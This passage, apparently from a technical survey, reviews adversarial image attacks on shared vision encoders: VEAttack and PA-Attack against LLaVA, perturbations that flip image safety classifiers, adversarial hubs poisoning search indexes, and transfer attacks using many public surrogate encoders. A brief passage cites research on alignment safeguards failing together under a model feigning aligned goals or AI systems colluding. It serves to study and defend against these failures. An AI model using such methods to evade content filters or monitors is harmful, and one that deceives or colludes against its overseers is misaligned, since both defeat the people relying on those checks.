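With VEAttack, Mei and colleagues lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered patch tokens over 100 steps. PA-Attack, from a second paper by Mei and colleagues, adds guidance from a prototype, the average features of a group of unrelated photos. It chooses the prototype least like the image under attack and pulls the tokens towards it. Without this guidance, the attack tends to change a few tokens heavily and leave other attributes of the image intact. PA-Attack also concentrates on the patches that receive the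 most attention from the class token, and recalculates the attention weights after 50 of its 150 steps.

Both papers used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and a third assistant, OpenFlamingo, with 500 images per test. The table shows the results for the smaller LLaVA at 4/255.

| Test | Clean | VEAttack | PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
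| Flickr30k, captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| TextVQA, questions about text in the image (accuracy) | 37.1 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| VQAv2, general questions (accuracy) | 74.5 | 38.4 | 32.5 |
| POPE, whether an object is present (F1) | 84.5 | 42.8 | 33.6 |

Averaged over the three assistants, VEAttack at 4/255 reduced the COCO caption score by 94.5 percent. Its best-known figure for question answering, a 75.7 percent reduction, is for TextVQA alone. The reduction was 45.2 percent on VQAv2 and 37.3 percent on POPE. Halving the budget to 2/255 lowered the reduction to 90.6 percent on captions and 61.3 percent on TextVQA. Across all five tests and all three assistants at 4/255, the mean reduction was 75.1 percent for PA-Attack and 68.4 percent for VEAttack.

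VEAttack also worked on other heads that use CLIP. Mean zero-shot classification accuracy over 12 image collections fell from 58.8 to 7.3 percent at 4/255. In a search test on Flickr30k, the correct match dropped out of the first ten results for about 99 percent of altered images. The accuracy of a system that finds the object described by a phrase fell from 48.2 to 27.1 percent at 2/255.

Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack with APGD, a white-box attack that targets one task at a time. The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B did on three tasks when the attacker targeted each one. OK-VQA is a set of questions that require general knowledge as well as the image.

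| Attack | Captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD aimed at captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD aimed at VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD aimed at OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack on the encoder | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

Attacks aimed at one task were much less effective on the others. VEAttack, which targets the encoder, did more damage than any of these transferred attacks, but on each question-answering test, the attack aimed at that test did more damage than VEAttack. The strongest white-box attack in the paper reduced TextVQA accuracy to zero, while VEAttack reduced it to 10.1 percent.

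Mei and colleagues estimate that VEAttack would also be faster, taking about 7 hours on the full TextVQA test compared with about 38 for the strongest white-box attack. Adding the language model to VEAttack's objective nearly quadrupled the running time but hardly changed the results. LLaVA scored 7.3 instead of 7.1 on COCO captions and 5.4 instead of 6.3 on Flickr30k.

### Why question answering seems to hold up better

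In all of these experiments, question answering kept more of its clean score than captioning did. Under the attack by Hu and colleagues, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo kept an average of 67 percent of their question-answering accuracy but only about half of their caption scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that question-answering models learn linguistic shortcuts, which are patterns in the questions that predict the answer without the image. For example, a model asked what colour a banana is will usually be right if it says yellow. Mei and colleagues found a similar case when testing PA-Attack, where an assistant asked about the colour of a zebra could answer from general knowledge about zebras instead of the altered image.

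In the VEAttack paper, Mei and colleagues looked for evidence of this in LLaVA's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The words of the instruction received an average weight of 0.47 when the model answered questions and 0.35 when it wrote captions, while the image tokens received 0.08 and 0.10. The difference for the image tokens is small, and attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a model's answer depends on. The two question-answering tests support the idea better. Accuracy fell much further on TextVQA than on VQAv2, and TextVQA asks about writing in the image, such as a name on a sign, which a model can rarely guess from the question.

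The scoring also accounts for some of the gap. On the captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote under VEAttack, CIDEr fell by 94 percent, but ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence two texts share, fell by only 46 percent, about the same as the 48 percent fall in the model's VQAv2 accuracy. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, LLaVA kept 79 percent of its ROUGE-L score and 70 percent of its question-answering accuracy, so captioning lost less by that measure. CIDEr is probably the better guide to whether a caption is right, since a caption with the wrong subject can still share phrases like "is sitting on a" with a correct one. Still, comparing percentages from different measures does not show which head lost the most performance.

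Unlike caption scores, accuracy can also stay well above zero when a model is guessing. POPE has equal numbers of questions with yes and no answers, so a model that answers at random scores about 50 percent. Many of VQAv2's questions have yes-or-no answers too. The three assistants' clean accuracy on VQAv2 ranged from 48.5 to 75.6 percent, but under PA-Attack at 4/255 all three scored between 32.5 and 34.4 percent. This would be expected if the attack had removed most of the useful visual information and left each model to answer from the question alone. Scores on a blank image would help check this, but the tables compare attacked scores only with clean scores and with other attacks.

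Accuracy can fall below that level. VT-Attack, an older method that also uses text from the assistant's own captions, lowered LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy to about 21 percent at 4/255. An image that points to a wrong answer can lower accuracy more than one that carries no information. The remaining accuracy on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a shared encoder's failure doesn't reach the assistant. In the photo service, the assistant may still describe a typical zebra correctly while getting everything unusual about the photo wrong.

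### Newer assistants

Most of the assistants in these experiments date from 2023, but Mei and colleagues also tried PA-Attack on two later ones, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, with a budget of 8/255 and 300 steps. Qwen3-VL's score fell from 35.5 to 9.8 (72 percent) on a detection test, but only from 73.3 to 57.0 (22 percent) on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. InternVL2's score fell 31 percent on RealWorldQA and 27 percent on POPE.

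The average reduction over these four results was 38.0 percent, against 84.9 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same budget. But the LLaVA figure includes two captioning tests, and the newer models were not tested on captioning. POPE allows a more direct comparison. LLaVA's score dropped from 84.5 to 33.6 at half the budget, while InternVL2's dropped from 88.6 to 64.8. InternVL2 seems harder to attack this way, though one test cannot show whether newer assistants are more robust in general.

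Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked the encoders of four other open assistants: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. They used 1,000 photos and tested only one task, describing a photo in one sentence. Their smallest limit on pixel changes was 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13/255. A small language model judged whether the description had changed in meaning or, for targeted attacks, whether it matched a randomly chosen target image.

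Untargeted attacks at the smallest budget succeeded on 93.0 to 99.8 percent of photos, depending on the assistant. Targeted attacks succeeded much less often, with rates over the three budgets of 41 to 47 percent on Granite-Vision, 26 to 30 percent on FastVLM, 9 to 25 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and at most 2 percent on Phi-3.5-Vision. So an attacker can spoil the description almost every time, but may fail to make the assistant describe a particular harmless scene.

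These targeted rates may understate what an attacker could achieve. Zini and colleagues ran 50 steps, while the experiments on ImageBind ran up to 7,500. On Phi-3.5-Vision, quadrupling the budget did not raise the success rate, which suggests that the budget was not the obstacle and that the search itself may have stalled.

An attack can also look weak because of the distance measure it uses. Zini and colleagues minimised the squared difference between embeddings. In Mei and colleagues' tests on LLaVA at 4/255, a Euclidean objective left the caption score at 39.6, while a cosine objective cut it to 7.1. Lei and colleagues found the opposite on their small encoders, where the cosine objective sometimes failed completely and the Euclidean one succeeded on nearly every photo. An attacker can try both and keep whichever works, so a low success rate for one objective is weak evidence that the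 encoder is safe.

### One image through a whole system

None of these studies ran the same altered photos through every head of a single service and counted how many misled all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested classification on ordinary photos and text generation on thermal images, and Hu and colleagues used a different collection for most tasks. Each result is the failure rate of one head, and we can't calculate from these rates how often the heads fail together.

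If one head fails on a share a of the photos and another on a share b, the share p on which both fail can be anything in the range

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ p ≤ min(a, b)

If a service's generator and assistant failed at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, 64 and 68 percent, both could fail on anywhere from 32 to 64 percent of photos. The figure would be about 44 percent if the failures were independent. With a shared embedding, it should be near the top of the range, because a photo that comes close to its target should mislead both heads, while one that falls short may mislead neither.

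An example from the PA-Attack paper fits that prediction. After two rival attacks on a street photo, LLaVA's caption still said "a man is walking", and the model correctly answered questions about whether someone was crossing the street and whether a man was present. PA-Attack changed the subject of the caption to a clock, and both answers became wrong. The example covers one assistant and one photo that the researchers selected, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

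The experiments also mostly feed the altered pixels straight to the encoder, while a photo service may first compress uploads as JPEG files, which discards fine detail. Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the success rate of their attack on classification from 100 percent to 5 percent on ImageBind and 27 percent on AudioCLIP. When they included a simulation of the compression in the attack, success on compressed images rose to 88 and 94 percent, respectively. An attacker who knows how a service processes uploads can therefore undo most of this protection, but one who knows only the encoder may do much worse than the published figures suggest.

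## When safety filters and search share the encoder of the system they serve

A shared failure does the most harm when one head is meant to catch another's mistakes. The photo service has two safeguards against banned photos, its filter and its assistant, and each can fail separately. If the filter's threshold is too lenient, or the assistant's training doesn't cover some type of content, the other safeguard may still work. But if the encoder gives a banned photo an embedding like that of a harmless one, both safeguards receive the same wrong information, so the filter can't make up for the assistant's mistake.

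### What a second safeguard on the same encoder adds

Reliability engineers face the same problem when two backup pumps share a power supply. One of their standard tools, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables both components, and that the other failures happen independently. If each safeguard fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

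Here βp is the probability of a shared failure, and the squared term is the probability that both safeguards fail independently. The table uses p = 0.05, so each safeguard misses one banned photo in 20.

| β | P(both fail) | Banned photos that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.0070 | 1 in 142 |
| 0.5 | 0.0256 | 1 in 39 |
| 0.8 | 0.0401 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |

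Even a β of 0.1 nearly triples the number of photos that get through. At 0.8, almost all the joint failures are shared ones, so another filter on the same encoder would hardly help. It would raise the exponent from 2 to 3 but lower the probability only from 0.0401 to 0.0400. A filter that missed 80 percent of banned photos would do as well if its failures were independent of the assistant's, because the two safeguards together would miss 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of the photos.

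The value of 0.8 is illustrative. Measuring β would require running the same inputs through both safeguards and counting the joint failures, which the experiments on many tasks did not do. The model also treats failures as accidents that happen at a fixed rate, but an attacker who can mislead the encoder at will raises both p and β.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems behave as intended. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent and 0.1 when they always fail together. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Five of the conditions could each make three of the techniques fail: training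 on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. A sixth, collusion between AI systems, could make the two that rely on more than one AI fail. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap partly to the standard training pipeline that all three techniques use.

By contrast, two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, had only one weakness in common. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The 80 percent figure above illustrates this trade-off. Their table is based on judgment rather than measurement and covers training methods rather than encoders, so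 it supports the general argument but gives no estimate of β for a photo service.

### How well image safety classifiers withstand perturbations

Building the filter on something other than the shared encoder should lower β, but it may also make the filter worse. UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues' comparison of image safety classifiers, has some evidence of this. Its only conventional classifier not built on CLIP is NudeNet, a smaller network that its developers trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled images. Qu and colleagues also used three assistants as classifiers by asking them whether an image was safe, and tested the robustness of two, LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

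For each classifier, they drew three samples of 500 images that it had labelled correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 of its range, or about 2.6/255, using random noise and three standard methods of computing adversarial perturbations. One of these methods, PGD, works in many small steps. The table shows the percentage of real photos that kept the correct label. The column without noise is the plain average of the three adversarial methods.

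| Classifier | Built on | All four methods | Without noise | PGD alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | own network | 29.9 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | CLIP | 41.3 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Q16 | CLIP | 41.7 | 22.3 | 0.2 |
| NSFW Detector | CLIP | 50.7 | 34.2 | 0.1 |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | 50.7 | 34.3 | 0.1 |
| InstructBLIP | assistant | 56.3 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| LLaVA | assistant | 72.5 | 65.1 | 71.2 |

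Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on large pretrained models are more robust than small ones trained from scratch. Averaged over all four methods, NudeNet was the least robust. It also did worse on unaltered images. For sexual content, the only category it covers, its F1 score, which counts both missed images and false alarms, was 0.624, compared with 0.738 to 0.785 for the three CLIP-based classifiers that cover the category. An operator who replaced a CLIP-based filter with NudeNet to gain independence would therefore have a less accurate filter that is also easier to mislead with weak perturbations.

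CLIP's advantage disappears under PGD, which left all five conventional classifiers with at most 0.2 percent of their correct labels. The average also overstates the classifiers' resistance to deliberate perturbations because it includes random noise, which almost never changed a label. NudeNet is the only classifier in the comparison that its developers trained from scratch, so its weakness may come from its design or training data rather than from the lack of a pretrained encoder.

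LLaVA did best, and it also uses CLIP, so heads that share an encoder are not all equally robust. But its lead over the CLIP-based filters might shrink under an embedding attack. Qu and colleagues perturbed the images to change LLaVA's final answer, whereas Mei and colleagues, in their experiments on assistants, did heavy damage to LLaVA by targeting its encoder.

Filters that guard an image generator have a further difficulty because they have to judge AI-generated pictures. The four CLIP-based filters averaged 35.5 to 44.4 percent on such pictures over all four methods, compared with 41.3 to 50.7 percent on real photos. Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers were less confident about AI-generated images to begin with, so a smaller change could flip the label.

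UnsafeBench does not measure β, because it uses a new set of perturbations for each classifier and does not test whether one altered image misleads several of them. It reports that researchers often pair Q16 with NudeNet and block an image if either one flags it. Q16 does not cover sexual content and NudeNet covers nothing else, so the pair covers more than either classifier alone. But neither can back up the other, even though their encoders differ.

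### Robot filters that use the planner's embedding

Robotics research compares shared and separate encoders more directly. Many robots plan with a world model, a network trained to predict the results of the robot's actions. Its encoder turns camera images into an embedding, which roboticists call a latent. A dynamics model then predicts the next embedding from the current one and a proposed action, and a planner uses these predictions to choose actions.

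Engineers can build a safety filter on the same embedding. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a latent safety filter as a value function, which estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable failure, and a fallback policy, which steers the robot away from it. The fallback policy takes over when the value function rates the planner's action as too dangerous. The studies of these filters don't involve attackers, and most of the failures happen because the embedding lacks a fact that safety depends on.

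Sometimes the sensor never recorded the information a safety filter needs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. In 20 trials, a filter with only an ordinary camera let the wax overheat 85 percent of the time, while a filter that also had an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time.

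Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of image reveals about whether the wax is overheating. If Y is the safety label, X the image and H the uncertainty (entropy), the measure is

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

which is 0 if the image reveals nothing and 1 if it settles the question. The result was 0.22 for ordinary images and 0.80 for infrared ones. Plain accuracy nearly hid this difference, because a simple classifier was right 87 percent of the time with ordinary images and 97 percent with infrared. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, the figures were 63 and 98 percent. An operator who checked only the overall accuracy of a filter could easily miss a gap like this.

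In another experiment, the robot poured from an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera could show a spill after it happened, but it could not show beforehand whether the bottle contained rice. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only world model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of one. A version with a touch sensor made that mistake once in 50 trials.

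An encoder can also discard information that the sensor did record. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests this in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block sits in a random place. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Training rewards the encoder for predicting the next embedding, which it can do well without recording the block's position.

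Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs. The shared design builds the filter on the embedding that the planner uses. The jointly trained design also shares the planner's embedding, but the world model learns to predict whether an action is safe as well, so both tasks shape the embedding. The separate design gives the filter its own small encoder, trained only on the safety labels. They set each filter to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions, then compared how many safe actions each one refused.

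They also measured how thoroughly each embedding mixes safe and dangerous situations. They grouped similar embeddings and actions into cells and called the share of safe actions in cells that also contain a dangerous one the overlap. If cell j holds aⱼ safe and bⱼ dangerous actions, then

overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

If a cell holds nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes a single decision for the whole cell must refuse all ten to block the dangerous one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while blocking every dangerous action in the data.

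Another test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter passes if it refuses the action only in the dangerous scene. The table gives all results as percentages.

| Filter built on | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs passed | Goals reached | Episodes ending in contact with a wall / the block |
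|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | | | | 72 | 37 / 11 |
| Planner's embedding | 96–97 | 30.2 | 0 | 39 | 1 / 3 |
| Jointly trained embedding | 94–96 | 31.8 | 10 | 32 | 0 / 1 |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46 | 16.1 | 86 | 72 | 6 / 1 |

The filter on the planner's embedding made the same decision for both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. All three filters met the overall limit of about 2 percent, but their error rates were higher on actions that were dangerous because of the block. The filter on the planner's embedding accepted 15.3 percent of these actions, the jointly trained filter 11.6 percent and the separate filter 2.9 percent.

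More episodes ended against a wall with the separate design, although far fewer than without a filter. Its advantage also depended on a strict limit on how many dangerous actions the filters could accept. When Mootz and colleagues raised that limit to 20 percent, all three filters refused about 4 percent of safe actions. The separate encoder also had a different architecture and a much smaller embedding (20 numbers instead of 192), so separation was not the only difference. The evidence comes from one maze and one world model.

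Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, showed that a better filter cannot recover information the encoder has discarded. In their example, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and speed of rotation. They ran it twice with the pole in the same starting position. In one run the cart started at rest in the middle of the track, and in the other it started 1.5 metres from the middle and was already moving. The embeddings and the controller's actions were identical throughout, but one cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. Any monitor that uses only the embeddings and the actions must give the same output in both runs, however long a history it keeps. This applies the collision argument to a whole sequence of embeddings.

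The monitor fails in this way only when later embeddings contain no information about the lost quantity. If the cart's position affected the pole, a monitor could in principle infer it from how the pole moved. If the hidden quantity always settles within known bounds, a filter can allow for it with a safety margin. The photo service's filter usually gets only one embedding per upload, so it has no later embeddings to use.

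Checking whether the world model was working properly would not have helped with the cart either, because the model predicted each embedding correctly and the embeddings left out what went wrong. This limits a remedy from *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026). The paper studies filters whose world model makes wrong predictions, and finds that warning signals computed from that model can stay low while it is wrong. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One existing filter detects unfamiliar situations by measuring disagreement among several predictors, but the predictors hardly disagreed in the zone, and the car crashed.

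Cao and Bansal instead compared each predicted embedding with the one the encoder computed from the next camera image. When the two differed, their filter assumed the worst case within a range that grew with the error, and steered the car away in time. Comparing predictions with new images provides a check that agreement among the predictors does not. But the same encoder processes those images, so the method can detect only errors that show up in the embedding.

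### Training the shared encoder for safety

Training an encoder to keep safety information could help if the encoder would otherwise discard it, but the evidence is mixed. In the maze, joint training hardly changed the filter. In the cart example, Mootz and colleagues added a training term that made the encoder keep the cart's position recoverable. They estimated that a filter on the embedding could guarantee safety over some part of the track for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term, and for none of the 29 usable encoders without it. Nearly all the encoders of both kinds kept the cart on the track in practice, so the term improved what a filter could guarantee rather than reducing accidents. The cart encoders also received exact physical measurements instead of images, and their extra term had ten times the weight of the other terms, while the maze's safety term had a weight of one.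 Joint training may need a similarly heavy weight on a specific quantity to work.

Training a shared encoder for the filter can improve the filter but also harm the other parts that use the encoder. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built filters on five pretrained vision encoders and one trained with the world model. They tested each in three simulated tasks, first with the encoder frozen and then with its weights adjusted during the filter's training. Adjusting the encoder reduced safety violations in 16 of the 18 cases. Six filters with frozen encoders led to more violations than having no filter, but only two did after adjustment.

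But adjusting the encoder changed its embeddings, so the dynamics model, which had been trained on the old ones, no longer worked. Retraining a world model took one to two days on average for each task and encoder. Some of the adjusted filters were also too cautious. In a task where a car has to reach a goal among hazards, the car succeeded less often with five of the six adjusted filters than with their frozen versions. With the filter on the R3M encoder, the success rate fell from 86 to 32 percent.

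Tabbara and colleagues also found that VC1, an encoder that had beaten R3M in earlier tests of robot control, sometimes did worse than R3M as the basis for a safety filter. An operator who chooses a shared encoder for its performance on the main task therefore can't assume that it keeps the information the filter needs.

### One altered item in a search index

One bad embedding in a search index can affect queries from many users. In a high-dimensional space, some items, called hubs, lie unusually close to many unrelated points. Hubs occur by accident and turn up in results where they don't belong. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* that a small perturbation can turn an ordinary image or sound into a far stronger hub.

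Researchers stored 5,000 photos in an index built on ImageBind, added one photo with pixel values changed by at most 16/255 of their range, and searched the index with 25,000 captions. Over 100 trials, each with a different altered photo, the altered photo was the top result for an average of 21,136 captions, or about 85 percent. The unaltered photo that most often ranked first did so for 102 captions.

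The idea behind the attack is to aim at the centre of the queries instead of at any single one. Zhang and colleagues took the embeddings of 100 sample captions, scaled them to length 1 and averaged them:

c = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ / ‖qᵢ‖

They then altered the photo so that its embedding pointed as close as possible to the direction of c. This worked on thousands of captions outside the sample, because caption embeddings cluster together and a point near their centre is fairly close to all of them.

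Such a photo can outrank the one that a caption describes because the contrastive loss leaves matching photos and captions some distance apart. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a photo and its correct caption is 0.311. The centre of the captions has an average similarity of 0.454 to the individual captions, and the altered photo reached 0.392, so it was closer to a typical caption than that caption's own photo was.

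Searches with an image query were much harder to disrupt. In an index of 200 bird photos, the altered photo was the top result for only 5.5 percent of image queries, though it was in the top ten for 88 percent. Photo embeddings are already fairly similar to one another, averaging 0.292 between random pairs, so a hub has less advantage over genuine matches. In a collection of 816 recordings, an altered sound was the top result for 52 percent of text queries.

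How much harm a hub does depends on how many results the service uses. With the altered photo in the index, the share of captions that returned a correct photo in first place fell from 48.4 to 10.9 percent. The share with a correct photo among the first ten fell only from 81.0 to 79.8 percent, because one hub pushes the other results down by one place. A user who looks through a page of results would mostly notice an irrelevant picture at the top, but a program that takes only the top result would usually get a wrong one.

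An altered photo shown to the assistant spoils the answers about that photo, but a hub in the search index affects searches by people who never uploaded anything unusual. The attacker has to submit the hub only once, because the service compares every later query with its stored embedding. The content filter may not catch it, since the photo itself can be harmless and its embedding resembles an average of ordinary captions. The damage lasts until the service notices the problem and either deletes the item or computes new embeddings for the whole collection with a different encoder.

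Defences against natural hubs give some protection. One such defence, query normalisation, keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that ranks highly for too many of them. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut the share of queries for which the altered photo ranked first from 85.1 percent to zero. It did much less against hubs aimed at one subject. The researchers divided the captions into 1,000 groups with similar meanings and made hubs for individual groups. Without the defence, such a hub was the top result for every caption in its group. With the defence, it was still the top result for 95.3 percent of them, because it seldom ranks highly for the queries in the bank.

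*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) instead counts how often each item appears in results for queries of another kind, such as a sound returned for text searches, and flags items with unusually high counts. This method needs a record of searches, so it can identify a hub only after users have begun to receive it.

Query normalisation protects the index only while its corrections are up to date. The service must recompute them whenever the collection changes, which takes a lot of computation for a large index that grows all day. If it recomputes them only occasionally, a new hub has no correction and can appear at the top of searches until the next update.

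## How far the failure reaches systems with other encoders

A rival photo service may use a different encoder, g instead of f. The collision argument does not apply to that service, because an altered wolf photo that gets a sheep's embedding from f may still get a wolf's embedding from g.

How independent the two services are depends on how their encoders are related. The encoders may have identical weights, or one may be a fine-tuned copy of the other, trained further for a new purpose. Separate teams may also have trained them, by the same method on different data or by different methods. Perturbations tend to transfer less well between more distantly related encoders, but how much less depends on the attacker's goal and how many surrogates they use.

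### Identical weights and fine-tuned copies

Zhang and colleagues, who aligned photos with false labels in ImageBind, also tested whether such photos misled other encoders. They used 100 photos, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. ImageBind and one version of OpenCLIP are vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. AudioCLIP and another version of OpenCLIP are ResNets, which pass small filters across the image. The table shows the percentage of photos that each target encoder gave the attacker's label.

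| Surrogate | ImageBind (ViT) | OpenCLIP (ViT) | AudioCLIP (ResNet) | OpenCLIP (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT) | 100 | | 1 | 0 |
| AudioCLIP | 0 | 0 | | 92 |
| OpenCLIP (ResNet) | 0 | 0 | 88 | |
| Both OpenCLIP versions | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

With one surrogate, the attack succeeded 88 to 100 percent of the time within an architecture and at most 1 percent of the time across architectures. But the models in the successful pairs also seem to share origins. ImageBind uses a frozen OpenCLIP image encoder, so the two ViTs are probably the same network or closely related. AudioCLIP likewise started from a ResNet version of CLIP. The table includes no pair with the same architecture and clearly separate training, so it cannot show how much of the transfer comes from architecture and how much from shared origins.

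In the last row, a single altered photo misled all four encoders. Two were the surrogates and the other two were their relatives, so this doesn't show that the attack reaches unrelated encoders. Still, a change of 16/255 was enough to mislead two very different encoders at once, so an attacker who has narrowed a service's encoder down to two public candidates does not need to know which one it is.

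Fine-tuning a copy of an encoder can stop perturbations made for the original from transferring to the copy. The AudioCLIP results come from a partly trained version that its developers provided for compatibility with CLIP. The perturbations did not transfer to the final version, which was trained further on sound and images together.

Other fine-tuned copies remain close enough to serve as surrogates. Hu and colleagues tested this with the attack they had used on more than 20 CLIP-based systems. When they made 8/255 perturbations on a ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional encoder trained on matching images and texts, seven versions of three segmentation systems kept an average of 22 percent of their clean scores. When the surrogate was a copy fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photos, the systems kept 21 percent.

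The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' attack was targeted and Hu and colleagues' was untargeted. If further training rearranges the embedding space, the point a targeted attacker aims for may no longer match the chosen label. AudioCLIP's extra training may also have changed the weights more than the ImageNet training did.

### Separately trained encoders

The zeros in the table apply only to targeted attacks with one surrogate, so they don't show that ViTs and ResNets fail independently. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, perturbations made on a ViT lowered the caption score of CapDec, a captioning system built on a ResNet version of CLIP, from 92.4 to 40.6. Perturbations made on ConvNeXt-L lowered it to 29.7. On two segmentation systems built on ViTs, the ConvNeXt-L surrogate did more damage than the ViT surrogate. Hu and colleagues also randomly resized the images during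 the attack, which may have helped the perturbations transfer.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested transfer to a wider range of encoders. They computed one universal perturbation with a budget of 12/255. The attack minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

averaged over many images x, where f₁ to f_k are the surrogates used at the current step. Each term involves only one encoder, so the surrogates can differ in architecture, training loss and embedding size.

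Huang and colleagues drew the surrogates from pools of 16, 32 and 64 public CLIP-type encoders. Each step used a quarter of the pool and favoured the encoders that the current perturbation misled least. They then tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pools: five versions of OpenAI's CLIP and four encoders from other teams, including a SigLIP model. The table shows the average percentage of clean performance that these nine encoders lost. The first column covers eight image collections, including ImageNet, and the last is based on how often a caption retrieves the right photo as its top result.

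| Pool of surrogates | Zero-shot classification, all collections | ImageNet alone | Search by caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 31.2 | 34.5 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 65.8 |

With 64 surrogates, the loss in classification ranged from 57.1 percent on one collection to 97.8 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. An attacker could add this perturbation to any photo without further computation and without knowing which encoder a service uses.

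None of the nine encoders was in the pools, but all of them, like the surrogates, learned by matching images with texts. Some also shared training data with surrogates, including one trained on LAION-2B and one on DataComp, two large public collections of web images. The test therefore shows that separately trained members of the CLIP family share weaknesses, but it cannot show that all encoders do.

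### Why more public encoders help the attacker

A perturbation made on one surrogate exploits some weaknesses that other encoders share and some that are peculiar to the surrogate. Averaging over many surrogates favours the shared ones. A simple model shows the effect. For each encoder, let the gradient be the direction of pixel change that disturbs its embedding most, scaled to length 1, and suppose that the gradients of any two encoders have a cosine similarity of ρ. If the attacker averages the gradients of N surrogates, the cosine similarity between the average and the gradient of an unseen encoder is

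ρ / √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

With ρ = 0.05, this is 0.05 for one surrogate, 0.15 for 16, 0.18 for 32 and 0.20 for 64. It cannot exceed √ρ, or about 0.22. If ρ is zero, extra surrogates do not help.

The measured losses follow a similar pattern, with a large gain from 1 to 16 surrogates and a small one from 32 to 64. This doesn't establish the model, which ignores that real attacks take many steps and that some encoders are more closely related than others. When encoders fall into unrelated groups, as the ViTs and ResNets did in the targeted test, the attacker needs a surrogate from each group. In Huang and colleagues' untargeted attack, perturbations made on ViTs transferred to ResNets, but those made on ResNets transferred poorly to ViTs.

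A larger pool adds little computing time if the attack uses only one encoder per step. With a pool of 16, this took 0.3 days on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with 8.0 days for using all 16 at every step, and the results were about equally strong. The method for choosing surrogates made little difference. Random choice from the pool of 16 gave an average loss of 66.9 percent, close to the 69.2 percent from the selective method and far above the 48.4 percent from one surrogate.

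Each new public encoder gives attackers another surrogate, even if no service uses it. A company that trains its own encoder and keeps the weights secret avoids direct white-box and gray-box attacks, but its encoder may still resemble the public ones.

### Encoders trained for different objectives

Two encoders differ more when one was trained to match images with texts and the other to sort photos into fixed categories. Hu and colleagues used both kinds as surrogates to attack seven segmentation systems, with the same architecture within each comparison. The systems kept 36 percent of their clean scores on average after an attack with an image-text ViT, and 68 percent after an attack with a ViT trained to classify ImageNet photos. For ConvNeXt-L, the figures were 22 and 59 percent.

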